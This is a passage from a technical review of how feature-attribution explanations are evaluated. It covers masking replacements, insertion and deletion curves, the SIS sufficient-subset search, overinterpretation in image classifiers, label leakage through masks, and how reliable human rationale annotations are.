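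Such small sets limit the possible overlap with an annotation. If an object fills 40% of a photograph, a sufficient set that covers 4% of the photograph has an IoU of at most 0.1 with the object. The sizes of the sets also depend on the masking value, which was 0 in all of these experiments.

#### A medical application

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, used complete sets to find a small change that would make a classifier label a healthy-looking image diseased. Their method finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased and looks up that image's complete set. It then moves the pixel values in a small patch of the healthy-looking image step by step towards the values in that set. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger patch.

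The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With complete sets, the method changed the label for 85% of the scans and 67% of the lesions within fairly small limits on how much the image could change. At those limits, it did better than the same method with sufficient sets and two image generators. With looser limits, the generators changed more of the lesion labels.

This suggests that complete sets contain useful information about the classifier, but it doesn't directly test where the evidence lies. The method copies only a sorted list of pixel values from the complete set, without their arrangement, so a successful change may show that brightness or colour alone can change the label. Kelly and colleagues present the images as a way to audit the classifier, not as pictures of realistic disease, and have not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful.

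### What to put in place of a masked feature

All of these results depend on what the model receives as input in place of a removed feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that remove features and found that they do so in widely different ways. The table lists the common choices.

| Replacement | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Zero, or black pixels | Black can be evidence in its own right |
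| Average value in the dataset | A uniform patch has edges and a shape |
| Randomly sampled values | Results vary between runs, and neighbouring values don't fit together |
| Blur | Small blurred regions remain recognisable |
| Generated fill | The generator may put the evidence back |
| Deleting words | The remaining words can form new phrases |
| A mask token in place of each word | The classifier may never have seen it while learning the task |

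Removing words from a text can easily add evidence. Deleting "bad but" from "not bad but good" leaves "not good", which reverses the meaning. A mask token keeps the remaining words in their places, but it helps only if the model has learned to treat it as missing information. Carter and colleagues had a similar problem with DNA sequences. They masked each base with the standard code for an unknown base, but the model had not seen that code in training because they had filtered out sequences containing it.

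For images, Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement for each curve. They started the insertion curve from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because a network may predict "balloon" when an oval region appears on a plain canvas. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good network can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both curves. Areas under the curves are therefore not comparable between the two papers, even for the same network and photographs.

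Carter and colleagues compared several values for replacing removed inputs in their beer-review networks. In a linear model, the average value and randomly sampled values change the output by the same amount on average. They found this was roughly true of their neural networks too, and chose the average because it takes less computation and gives the same result every time. Zeros changed the predictions more, which they took as a sign that a zero itself carries information.

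In medical images, the wrong replacement can imitate the disease. Geiger and colleagues point out that low values in pressure recordings from the oesophagus can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Replacing a diseased region with zeros then leaves the sign of disease in place. They avoid this problem with synthetic healthy recordings, although they use these as baselines for integrated gradients and not for masking tests.

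Generated fill looks natural, but it can hide a shortcut. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) revisits the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. If we mask the snow and fill the gap with a generator, it will probably add more snow, and the prediction won't change. If we mask the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which adds evidence.

Covert and colleagues might not count this as an error. They argue that the right way to remove features is to average the model's predictions over the values those features could plausibly have, given the features that remain, and that only this method is consistent with the rules of probability. By that standard, filling the gap with snow is correct, because the rest of the picture implies snow. The disagreement is over what the test should measure. A plausible fill shows what the remaining features imply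 for the model's prediction, including what they imply about the missing part. Testing whether the classifier responds to the snow itself requires filling the gap with something else, even if the resulting picture is unlikely.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Masking can produce inputs unlike most of the training data, such as photographs with large grey patches or reviews only three words long. When the probability falls after masking, the model may have lost its evidence, or the drop may be a response to an unusual input. Picard and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues (2019) with this objection, and cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) for the point that a network's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights.

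Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement affects the results. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion area on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed substantially with the replacement, so researchers could make a method look better by choosing one that favours it.

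Even in a linear model, the way features are removed can change which one appears more important. Suppose f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (10, 1). Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 3, so x₁ appears more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 to each feature separately changes the output by an average of 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ appears more important. Picard and colleagues prove that in a linear model, methods such as integrated gradients are optimal when features are replaced with zeros, while plain gradients are optimal when noise is added.

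The insertion rankings were much more stable, but worryingly, this was because they depended mostly on images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the network's internal representation of each masked image with those of the training images. About 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion area came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an almost empty picture, so it favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again.

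*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for similar reasons. It also reports that sharp maps score better on deletion, while maps that spread more widely, and so include secondary evidence, score better on insertion. A map's shape can therefore affect its rank in these tests, as it does with overlap scores.

Picard and colleagues found no standard replacement that both removed information well and kept the images familiar. The more information a replacement removed, the stranger the images became. Most replacements also failed a simpler check, because ResNet50 confidently predicted some class even when the replacement covered the whole image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly warns that entirely black images can produce high confidence. It concludes that a large insertion area shows the pixels are sufficient only along the particular sequence of masked images in the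 test.

The model's output for a fully masked input is worth reporting, because every set of features may look sufficient if the network already predicts "snowmobile" for a blank image. In that case, under Kelly and Chockler's definition, the explanation is the empty set, and the procedure of Carter and colleagues returns no set at all.

As an alternative, Picard and colleagues computed a replacement image by adjusting it until the activations in the network's last layer before the output were close to zero. This image offered a better balance between removing information and staying familiar to the network. But each network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

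Comparing a map's score with that of a random feature order also helps. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced features with random numbers and found that SHAP's average insertion score was below that of a random order. This could mean that the maps are poor or that the replacement doesn't suit them. Repeating the test with a second type of replacement is an easy way to find out which is more likely.

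### Retraining on masked inputs

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on masked ones. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) method, researchers mask the highest-ranked features in every training and test input, train a new network and measure its accuracy, repeating this for each fraction of features removed. If accuracy falls, it can't be because the grey patches are unfamiliar, since the network was trained on them. DeYoung and colleagues compare their averaged scores to ROAR but don't retrain the model.

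Retraining shows whether the remaining features contain enough information to learn the task, but not which features the original model used. Suppose every positive review contains "smells", "rich" and "delicious", and the original model ignores "delicious". If we remove "smells" and "rich" everywhere and retrain, the new model can learn to use "delicious" and be just as accurate. The test would suggest the removed words didn't matter, although the original model could not have made a positive prediction without them.

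The mask can also reveal the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a system in which one network selects words and another, trained together with it, predicts the label from the selection. If the selector keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one, the predictor can be right every time without using what the words mean. A network retrained on masked photographs could learn a similar code if the shape or position of the gaps differs between classes, whereas a fixed model has had no chance to learn one.

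Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues survey train a model with features missing from the start, or train a second model to imitate the original on masked inputs. Both include masked inputs in training, but the results describe the newly trained model, so a researcher still has to check that it behaves like the original. For example, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) produces masks that are faithful by design to the prediction from the masked image, so it uses insertion and deletion curves to test separately whether they also explain the prediction from the unmasked image.

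## Finding the smallest sets that suffice

When an attribution map determines which features a sufficiency test keeps, the result depends on the map. The SIS procedure of Carter and colleagues searches for sufficient sets by running the model on inputs with fewer and fewer features. It needs no map, only the model's outputs, a masking value and the decision threshold τ.

### The search

The search starts from an input whose output reaches τ.

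1. Mask each feature on its own and run the model each time. Then permanently mask the feature whose loss leaves the output highest.
2. Repeat this with the remaining features until none is left, recording the order.
3. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first sufficient input subset.
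4. Mask that subset in the original input and search again among the other features. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

The table shows the first backward pass for the four-word review. The score is 0.95 if "smells" and "rich" are both present; otherwise, it is 0.90 if "delicious" is present. The threshold is 0.85.

| Words still present | Without "smells" | Without "rich" | Without "delicious" | Without "bottle" | Masked next |
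|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | bottle |
| smells, rich, delicious | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | | delicious |
| smells, rich | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | smells |
| rich | | 0.10 | | | rich |

"Delicious" and "bottle" tie in the first row, but masking "delicious" first would give the same result. Restoring "rich" gives an output of 0.10 and adding "smells" raises it to 0.95, so the first subset is {smells, rich}. The second search covers only "delicious" and "bottle". It masks "bottle" first, because the output stays at 0.90, and returns {delicious}. "Bottle" alone gives 0.10, so the search ends.

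A forward search, which adds words one at a time and always picks the one that raises the output most, would have found "delicious" first. But if the model needs "smells", "rich" and "delicious" together, no single word or pair raises the output, so the search has no basis for choosing which words to add first. Carter and colleagues removed features instead because each run then tests all the remaining features together.

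The backward pass continues after the output falls below τ, because the output can rise above it again. For one handwritten 9, a network's probability dropped below the threshold of 0.7 and later returned to 0.704 on a much smaller set of pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a larger subset than necessary.

### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues wanted the collection of subsets to meet three criteria:

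- Each subset reaches τ on its own.
- No smaller set inside a subset reaches τ.
- The features outside all the subsets do not reach τ.

Checking the second criterion exactly would require trying every smaller set, so the search meets it only approximately. Carter and colleagues' first proposition is that dropping any single feature from a subset takes the output below τ, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one among all the sets visited on that backward pass. If a feature could be dropped with the output still at or above τ, the backward pass would have masked either that feature or another whose loss left the output at least as high, and would have reached a smaller sufficient set. The second proposition is that masking the whole collection changes the decision, unless the collection already includes every feature.

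A subset that meets these guarantees need not be the smallest. In the four-word review, the first subset has two words, although "delicious" is enough by itself. The first pass never tested "delicious" alone, because masking it did not lower the score while "smells" and "rich" were still unmasked.

The subset that the search returns can contain a smaller sufficient set. Suppose the words "not", "bad" and "good" together give an output of 0.90, and so does "good" alone, but "not bad" gives 0.60, "bad good" gives 0.40 and "not good" gives 0.10. With a threshold of 0.85, masking any single word makes the output too low. The search masks "good" first, because that leaves the highest output, so it never tests "good" alone and returns all three words.

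The subsets in a collection also never share a feature, which keeps their number manageable but can hide alternatives. If "smells rich" and "smells complex" would each be enough, the search can return only one of them, because both contain "smells".

In a simple model whose output rises with a weighted sum of the features, the first subset the search finds consists of the largest contributions and is the smallest possible. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

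The number of model calls grows with the square of the number of features. One backward pass over p features takes p(p + 1)/2 calls, which is 10 for four words, 2,080 for a 64-word review and about 525,000 for a 32 by 32 pixel image. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k calls. The calls within each step can run in parallel, but the steps, about pk in total, must run one after another.

### SIS, LIME and integrated gradients on beer reviews

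Carter and colleagues compared SIS with other rankings of the words, using a threshold of 0.85 and a network that predicts aroma ratings. When they kept as many words from each ranking as SIS had kept, the selections from LIME and integrated gradients often fell far short of the threshold.

To compare the methods at equal sufficiency, they restored words in the order each method ranked them until the output reached 0.85. The table shows how much of the review had to be restored for each method.

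| Ranking | Median share of the words | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Effect of masking each word alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

SIS had an advantage in both comparisons because it searches for exactly what they measure and uses the same masking value. LIME deleted words instead of replacing them with an average. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues summed the absolute values of 100 attributions per word, so a word that strongly lowered the predicted rating could rank near the top. Ranking words by masking each one alone was not much worse than SIS, and it takes 64 model calls for a 64-word review instead of 2,080.

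DNA sequences allowed a more independent check, because biologists already know which patterns many proteins bind to. Across 422 datasets, SIS subsets were closer to the known patterns than the other methods' selections were. This supports SIS if the networks had learned those patterns, which Carter and colleagues inferred from the networks' accuracy.

### Grouping the subsets to compare models

A single subset explains one decision, but collecting subsets from many inputs can show what a model tends to rely on. Carter and colleagues' original network was an LSTM, which processes words in order. They trained a second network on the same beer reviews, a convolutional network that processes three words at a time. The two networks' predictions correlated about equally well with the reviewers' ratings on test reviews (0.756 and 0.741). Carter and colleagues then pooled both networks' subsets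 for positive aroma predictions and used a clustering algorithm to group those with similar words.

| Frequent subsets in the cluster | Share from the LSTM |
|---|---|
| delicious | 0% |
| very nice | 0% |
| excellent | 5% |
| great, amazing, wonderful | 21% |
| best smelling | 47% |
| complex aroma | 70% |

They concluded that the convolutional network relied more on general praise and was worse at telling aroma from taste or appearance. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many subsets each network contributed. In 12 of the 13 clusters, most subsets came from the convolutional network, perhaps because it produced more of them or because the LSTM's were too varied to form clusters. Still, it is difficult to explain by subset counts alone why none of the 56 appearances of "delicious" came from the LSTM.

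The subsets also differed between two digit classifiers with test accuracies of 99.1% and 98.3%. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while those of the simpler, fully connected network were spread over the whole digit. In both tasks, one network's subsets were usually not enough for the other to reach the same decision.

### Batched Gradient SIS

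A 299 by 299 photograph has 89,401 pixels, so a single backward pass of the search, which masks every remaining pixel in turn at each step, would take about four billion model calls. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead used the gradient to estimate how masking each pixel would affect the output, which takes one backward calculation through the network. They then masked the 100 pixels estimated to lower the output least, and recalculated the gradient. A full pass took about 900 gradient calculations, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

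The final step still runs the network on the restored pixels, which guarantees that each subset is sufficient. But it restores pixels in blocks of 100, in an order based on estimates, so the guarantee about dropping a single feature no longer holds.

### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues used both searches to study what they call overinterpretation, which occurs when a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, three kinds of convolutional network needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of an image, or about 22 to 26 pixels, to reach 99% confidence.

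They then kept the last 5% of pixels in the backward order for each image, about 51 pixels, and replaced the rest with zeros. ResNet20, the smallest of the networks, classified 92.5% of test images correctly, both when given the whole image and when given only these pixels. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. All three networks were on average slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images.

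Four people tried to classify 100 images masked in the same way. Their average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the unmasked images correctly.

The gap is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair because the search chose pixels to suit a network, not a person. The search also aimed to preserve the network's own prediction, so if it succeeded, accuracy should be nearly the same on the full and masked images. It is more surprising that so few pixels are enough, and that people cannot see anything in them.

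On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. For a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. With the best 10% of pixels, the network's accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 77.2% on full photographs. ResNet50's accuracy fell much more, from 76.1% to 45.1%.

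Many of the selected pixels in the photographs lay near the border, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, however, the location of the pixels depended on the search method. The gradient search again chose mostly pixels near the edges, unlike the original search. ResNet20's pixels did gather along the bottom edge with the original search, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The border pixels in the photographs are sufficient, but another search might have found equally sufficient pixels elsewhere.

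### New networks trained on the selected pixels

To test whether the networks' confidence was only a reaction to unfamiliar inputs, Carter and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the 5% subsets alone and tested them on subsets of new images. A ResNet20 trained this way reached 92.5% accuracy, the same as on full images, while training on random 5% subsets gave 50.3%. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which the original networks had learned to use.

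The result was weaker on ImageNet. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%. When the correct label only had to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels did better, with 85.4% accuracy against 83.7%. A tenth of a large photograph is still almost 9,000 pixels, so a network can learn a lot from it however the pixels are chosen.

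### Does the choice of pixels reveal the label?

As described earlier, a retrained network may learn to predict the label from the positions of the unmasked pixels. This risk is serious here because the search chose those positions to support the prediction of the original network, which had seen the whole image.

Carter and colleagues' own results suggest that something like this happened. They trained new networks on subsets chosen by a different kind of network, and the table combines these results with the ones above.

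| Pixels chosen by | That network on its own subsets | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.9% when trained on 5% of the pixels, chosen by the more accurate ResNet18. The values of those pixels cannot contain more information than the full image, so ResNet18's selection must have helped. Carter and colleagues read these figures as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals for any network, but we would expect the same figures if the subsets revealed the first network's predictions to the second.

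Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They gave a network only the masks, which show where the important pixels are but not their values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% on full images. The masks came from variants of integrated gradients and another gradient method, so the figure for SIS could differ.

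They describe the leak with an identity from information theory, in which I stands for shared information, x′ for the masked image, C for the class and M for the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is everything the masked image reveals about the class. The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what a retraining test should measure. The second term, the leak, is what the mask reveals by itself. The last is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If every masked pixel has the same fill value, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the last term is zero and the full leak counts towards the result. Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each gap with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask hard to detect.

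Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?* using L2X, which trains one network to select parts of the input together with another that predicts the answer from them. On handwritten digits, L2X was 96.0% accurate with a single selected pixel, because the pixel's position encoded the answer. SIS searches without a second network, so a network can learn to read the positions only after the search.

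To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the judging network on random subsets, whose positions are unrelated to the label, and then test it on the selected subsets. Carter and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets but tested them only on random subsets and full images, so the overinterpretation study lacks this comparison, which would take little work to add.

Even then, a good score would not rule out a leak. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes word selections built to encode a label that still pass Jethani and colleagues' check. It reports that ten-word selections from film reviews scored 83.7%, above the cut-off for detecting a code. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a known trigger in an image, then replaces the selected pixels with those of the clean original instead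 of blanking them, so the mask leaves little trace.

A mask can leak real evidence about the image rather than an arbitrary code, for example by tracing the outline of a boat. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) treats the shape of a mask as a useful signal even for a network that has not trained on masked images. The retraining results therefore show that the pixels and their positions together predict the label, but not that the pixel values alone would. The original observation still holds, because the first networks were highly confident on these subsets without training on them.

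### Subsets for the wrong label

Another objection is that sufficient subsets may be too easy to find. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, ran the gradient search on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They paired four random ImageNet photographs with each of five random labels, and for every pair they found a sparse set of pixels that the network assigned to that label with high confidence. They conclude that SIS can work like an adversarial attack, which manipulates an image to force a chosen answer.

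Carter and colleagues search only for subsets that suffice for the class the network predicts, so they would not report a subset for "shovel" in a photograph classified as a dog. But if such a subset exists, finding one for "dog" is weak evidence that the network used those pixels when it saw the whole photograph. Running the search for several other classes would help, because a 50-pixel subset for "dog" is much stronger evidence if "shovel" needs 5,000 pixels than if it also needs about 50.

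Chefer and colleagues' finding also suggests a cleaner test of the leak. Someone could assign each training image a random class, search for a subset of its pixels that makes the original network predict that class, and train a new network to predict the class from these subsets. The images contain no information about the random classes, so if the new network succeeded on subsets prepared the same way from new images, the choice of pixels would have to be the reason.

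### Different networks, different subsets

The subsets do not transfer well between networks that have already been trained. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on its own 5% subsets of CIFAR-10 images. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, was 25.8% accurate on them. ResNet20 was 29.2% accurate and VGG16 was 27.5% accurate. All three transfer results are above the 10% expected by chance, so the networks share some evidence, but not much.

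Yet a new network can learn from the same subsets and reach about 95%. Carter and colleagues argue that the images contain many patterns that predict the label, and each network happens to learn some of them. The leak could also explain the result, since the positions may depend on how one network classifies images, and other networks may need training to use them. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a subset describes one trained network and may no longer apply after the same design is retrained.

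Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks, three of each design, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used ReX, the search tool that produced Kelly and Chockler's results. ReX requires a subset to keep the top label but sets no minimum confidence.

| Design | Type | Average share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | Convolutional | 5.0% to 8.1% |
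| EVA | Transformer | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | Transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | Convolutional | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The smallest subsets came from both convolutional networks and transformers, so network type alone doesn't explain the difference in size. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small subsets may be a sign of overfitting. But they also say that subset size seems to indicate how well a network handles masked images, which would make a small subset a strength. Size alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a small subset is a good or bad sign.

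They measured the overlap between subsets with the Dice coefficient, which is the same as F1. For photographs that the best network of each design classified correctly, F1 ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNext and ViT. The low value for EVA and Inception is partly due to the difference in subset size. EVA's subsets covered about 5% of an image on average, and Inception's about 22%. Two subsets of those sizes can have an F1 of at most 0.37, and random placement would give about 0.08.

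Networks can also differ in how the parts of a subset work together. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) finds minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original probability, then deletes patches from those sets one at a time. If the probability collapses, the network needs the patches jointly, but if it stays fairly high, each patch contributes some evidence of its own. Two networks with equally small subsets could therefore get different results.

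### Subset size and errors

Carter and colleagues' overinterpretation study found that smaller subsets of pixels sufficed for wrong predictions than for right ones at every confidence threshold tested. This held for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and for versions with noise, blur and other distortions. The networks were less confident in their wrong predictions, which should have made those subsets larger. Carter and colleagues took the smaller subsets as a sign that reliance on a few meaningless pixels causes real errors.

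Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. After allowing for differences between networks, subsets for wrong predictions were larger than those for correct ones by 2.6% of the image. The two studies used different images, networks and search methods, and Carter and colleagues included only predictions above a confidence threshold, which the subset also had to reach. An error made with 99% confidence may have little in common with a narrow choice between two similar classes.

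Kelly and colleagues suggest flagging a prediction for review if its subset has an unusual size. Even the direction of the effect varies, so anyone doing this would first have to establish the direction for their own network and search method. The effect is also small compared with the differences between networks.

Subset sizes also depend on how a network's confidence is calibrated. Carter and colleagues recalibrated their networks so that confidence better matched accuracy. For ResNet18, the average subset at 99% confidence grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test images reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048. Carter and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from comparing subset sizes between networks.

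### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overinterpretation. One was to average the outputs of five ResNet18s trained from different starting weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.2% to 96.1%, and the subsets became larger, often combining pixels from the subsets of individual networks. They count the larger subsets as an improvement because people classify images better when they see more of the pixels. But some of the growth follows from the averaging itself. A pattern that makes only one of the five networks confident raises the average only part of the way to the required confidence, so the subset must include enough pixels to make several networks confident. The extra pixels may be just as meaningless to a person as those in the smaller subsets.

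The other method, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It also produced larger subsets, and its effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, dropout | Distorted images, original | Distorted images, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
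| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout breaks up the sparse patterns, so the network has to learn more robust ones. The gain of five to six points on distorted images supports this. However, dropout also trains the network on images with missing pixels, so it may have learned not to assign 99% confidence to a class from two dozen pixels. If so, some of the original subsets were small because those networks had not been trained on masked images. Training with different amounts of dropout, and measuring both subset size and accuracy on distorted images, would help separate the two effects.

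## Testing the human annotation

Overlap scores treat every difference between the map and the annotation as an error in the map. Sometimes the annotation is wrong, because the annotator missed some of the evidence or marked unnecessary parts of the input. Researchers can check an annotation by comparing it with what other people marked, or by running a model with and without the annotated features.

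### Enough evidence or all of it

Annotators may mark enough evidence to justify a label without marking all of it. Suppose an annotator marks one of three equally long phrases that call a film dull, and the network uses all three. A map that correctly highlights all three has a GTC of 1 but an SC of only 1/3. A map that highlights only the marked phrase scores 1 on every measure, although it leaves out two of the three phrases the network used.

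The exhaustive marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much evidence is usually missing. In the film reviews, the original marks covered 7.5% of the words, while new annotators told to mark all the evidence covered 19.1%. In articles about clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The expected SC of a map that matched the exhaustive marks exactly would therefore be only about 0.39 against the original marks on the film reviews, and 0.31 on the articles.

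These are estimates, partly because the original figure for film reviews comes from 150 reviews and the exhaustive one from 50. The new annotators chose more passages per review (about 12 instead of 8), but their passages were also longer (13 words on average instead of 7), so some of the extra words may be padding around the same evidence.

Boxes in photographs can be larger or smaller than the area a person needs to recognise the object. If a person needs only a dog's face, and the face fills a fifth of the box, a map that covers exactly the face has an SC of 1 but a GTC and an IoU of 0.2. Boggust and colleagues found maps like this among correct predictions. If a person needs the rink to recognise a hockey puck, a network that uses the same evidence has a low SC, because the rink is outside the box. Replacing the box with an outline removes the background around the dog, but it still includes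 the dog's body and leaves out the rink. To fix both problems, researchers would have to ask people which parts of the picture they need.

### How far annotators agree

Most words in a text are not evidence, so two annotators agree on most of them even if they mark words at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of words on which the two annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each marks 10 words of a 100-word text, and 6 of these are the same. They agree on 92 words, but chance alone would give 82, so κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. Their F1 is 0.6.

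DeYoung and colleagues report these figures for six of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | Task | κ | F1 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
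| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | Does a passage support or refute a claim? | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |

They describe the agreement as substantial or better on every dataset. The highest figure is the least certain because it comes from only 24 documents. The standard deviation between documents is 0.196, so its standard error is about 0.04. The clinical-trial articles have no agreement figure because only one medical professional marked each article.

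The figures also measure different things. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked some documents and compared their marks with the existing ones. For the other three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote, which makes agreement look higher than it is.

The film reviews had only two annotators. Their average recall against the "majority" was 0.99 and their precision 0.69. We would expect this if the majority consisted of the words both had marked, because each annotator would then have marked all of them. If both marked similar numbers of words, their F1 with each other would be about 0.69, rather than the 0.80 they scored against the majority.

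### What the instructions change

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, reviewed how the creators of the seven datasets obtained their marks. They found details of the annotators but no full instructions for three datasets, and instructions but little about the annotators for the other four. They then ran their own experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, using 100 film-review snippets and 100 questions from CoS-E, with three annotators for each.

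The quality of the annotation depended heavily on the choice of workers. Among workers with an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks, about 17% of the submissions for the questions had no marked words, although the instructions said that such submissions would be rejected. Among workers with an approval rate above 95%, the share was 1.7%, but some still marked only the first word or random words like "the" and "is". Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial round.

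They tested seven versions of the instructions with these workers. The table shows four of the versions and how closely the annotations agreed with two attribution methods on the film snippets.

| Instruction | Words marked, snippets | Words marked, questions | Integrated gradients, κ | Gradient, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
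| Mark words that support the label | 36% | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mark words critical for predicting the label | 29% | 43% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Mark parts that support the label, with examples of long phrases | 45% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients matches the annotations better than the plain gradient does under the first instruction and worse under the other three, although the model and the maps' scores don't change. Part of the change comes from the threshold, because Chiang and Lee kept as many words from each map as the annotators marked on average. The κ values also overstate typical agreement, because they use only each map's best match among the three annotators.

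On the film snippets, annotators agreed most under the first instruction, and showing them examples did not improve agreement. Most of these patterns did not hold for the questions, so instructions that work well for one task need testing again on another. Agreement was higher overall on the questions, and Chiang and Lee suggest this is because people share more common sense than taste in films.

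### Running a model on what people marked

Agreement between annotators shows that an annotation is reproducible, but not that it contains enough for a model to reach its decision. Carter and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with a high aroma rating that their network also predicted to be high. They kept only the sentences that people had marked as being about aroma, masked the rest and calculated

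f(marked sentences) − f(whole review),

which is the ERASER sufficiency score with the sign reversed. The results varied widely, and the marked sentences often did not contain enough for the network to keep its decision.

Keeping only the marked sentences also tended to preserve the network's decision better in reviews where its sufficient input subset (SIS) was closer to those sentences. The correlation was 0.491, so closeness accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because if the SIS lies entirely inside the marked sentences, they already contain enough to produce the decision, and it can change only if the other words in them counteract the SIS.

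The annotation can fail these tests even when people marked the right sentences. They marked sentences that discuss aroma, but if the network predicts aroma from general praise elsewhere in the review, removing that praise takes away its evidence. The annotation can therefore be a good standard for what the network should use even if it poorly describes what the network does use.

### Six datasets and four kinds of model

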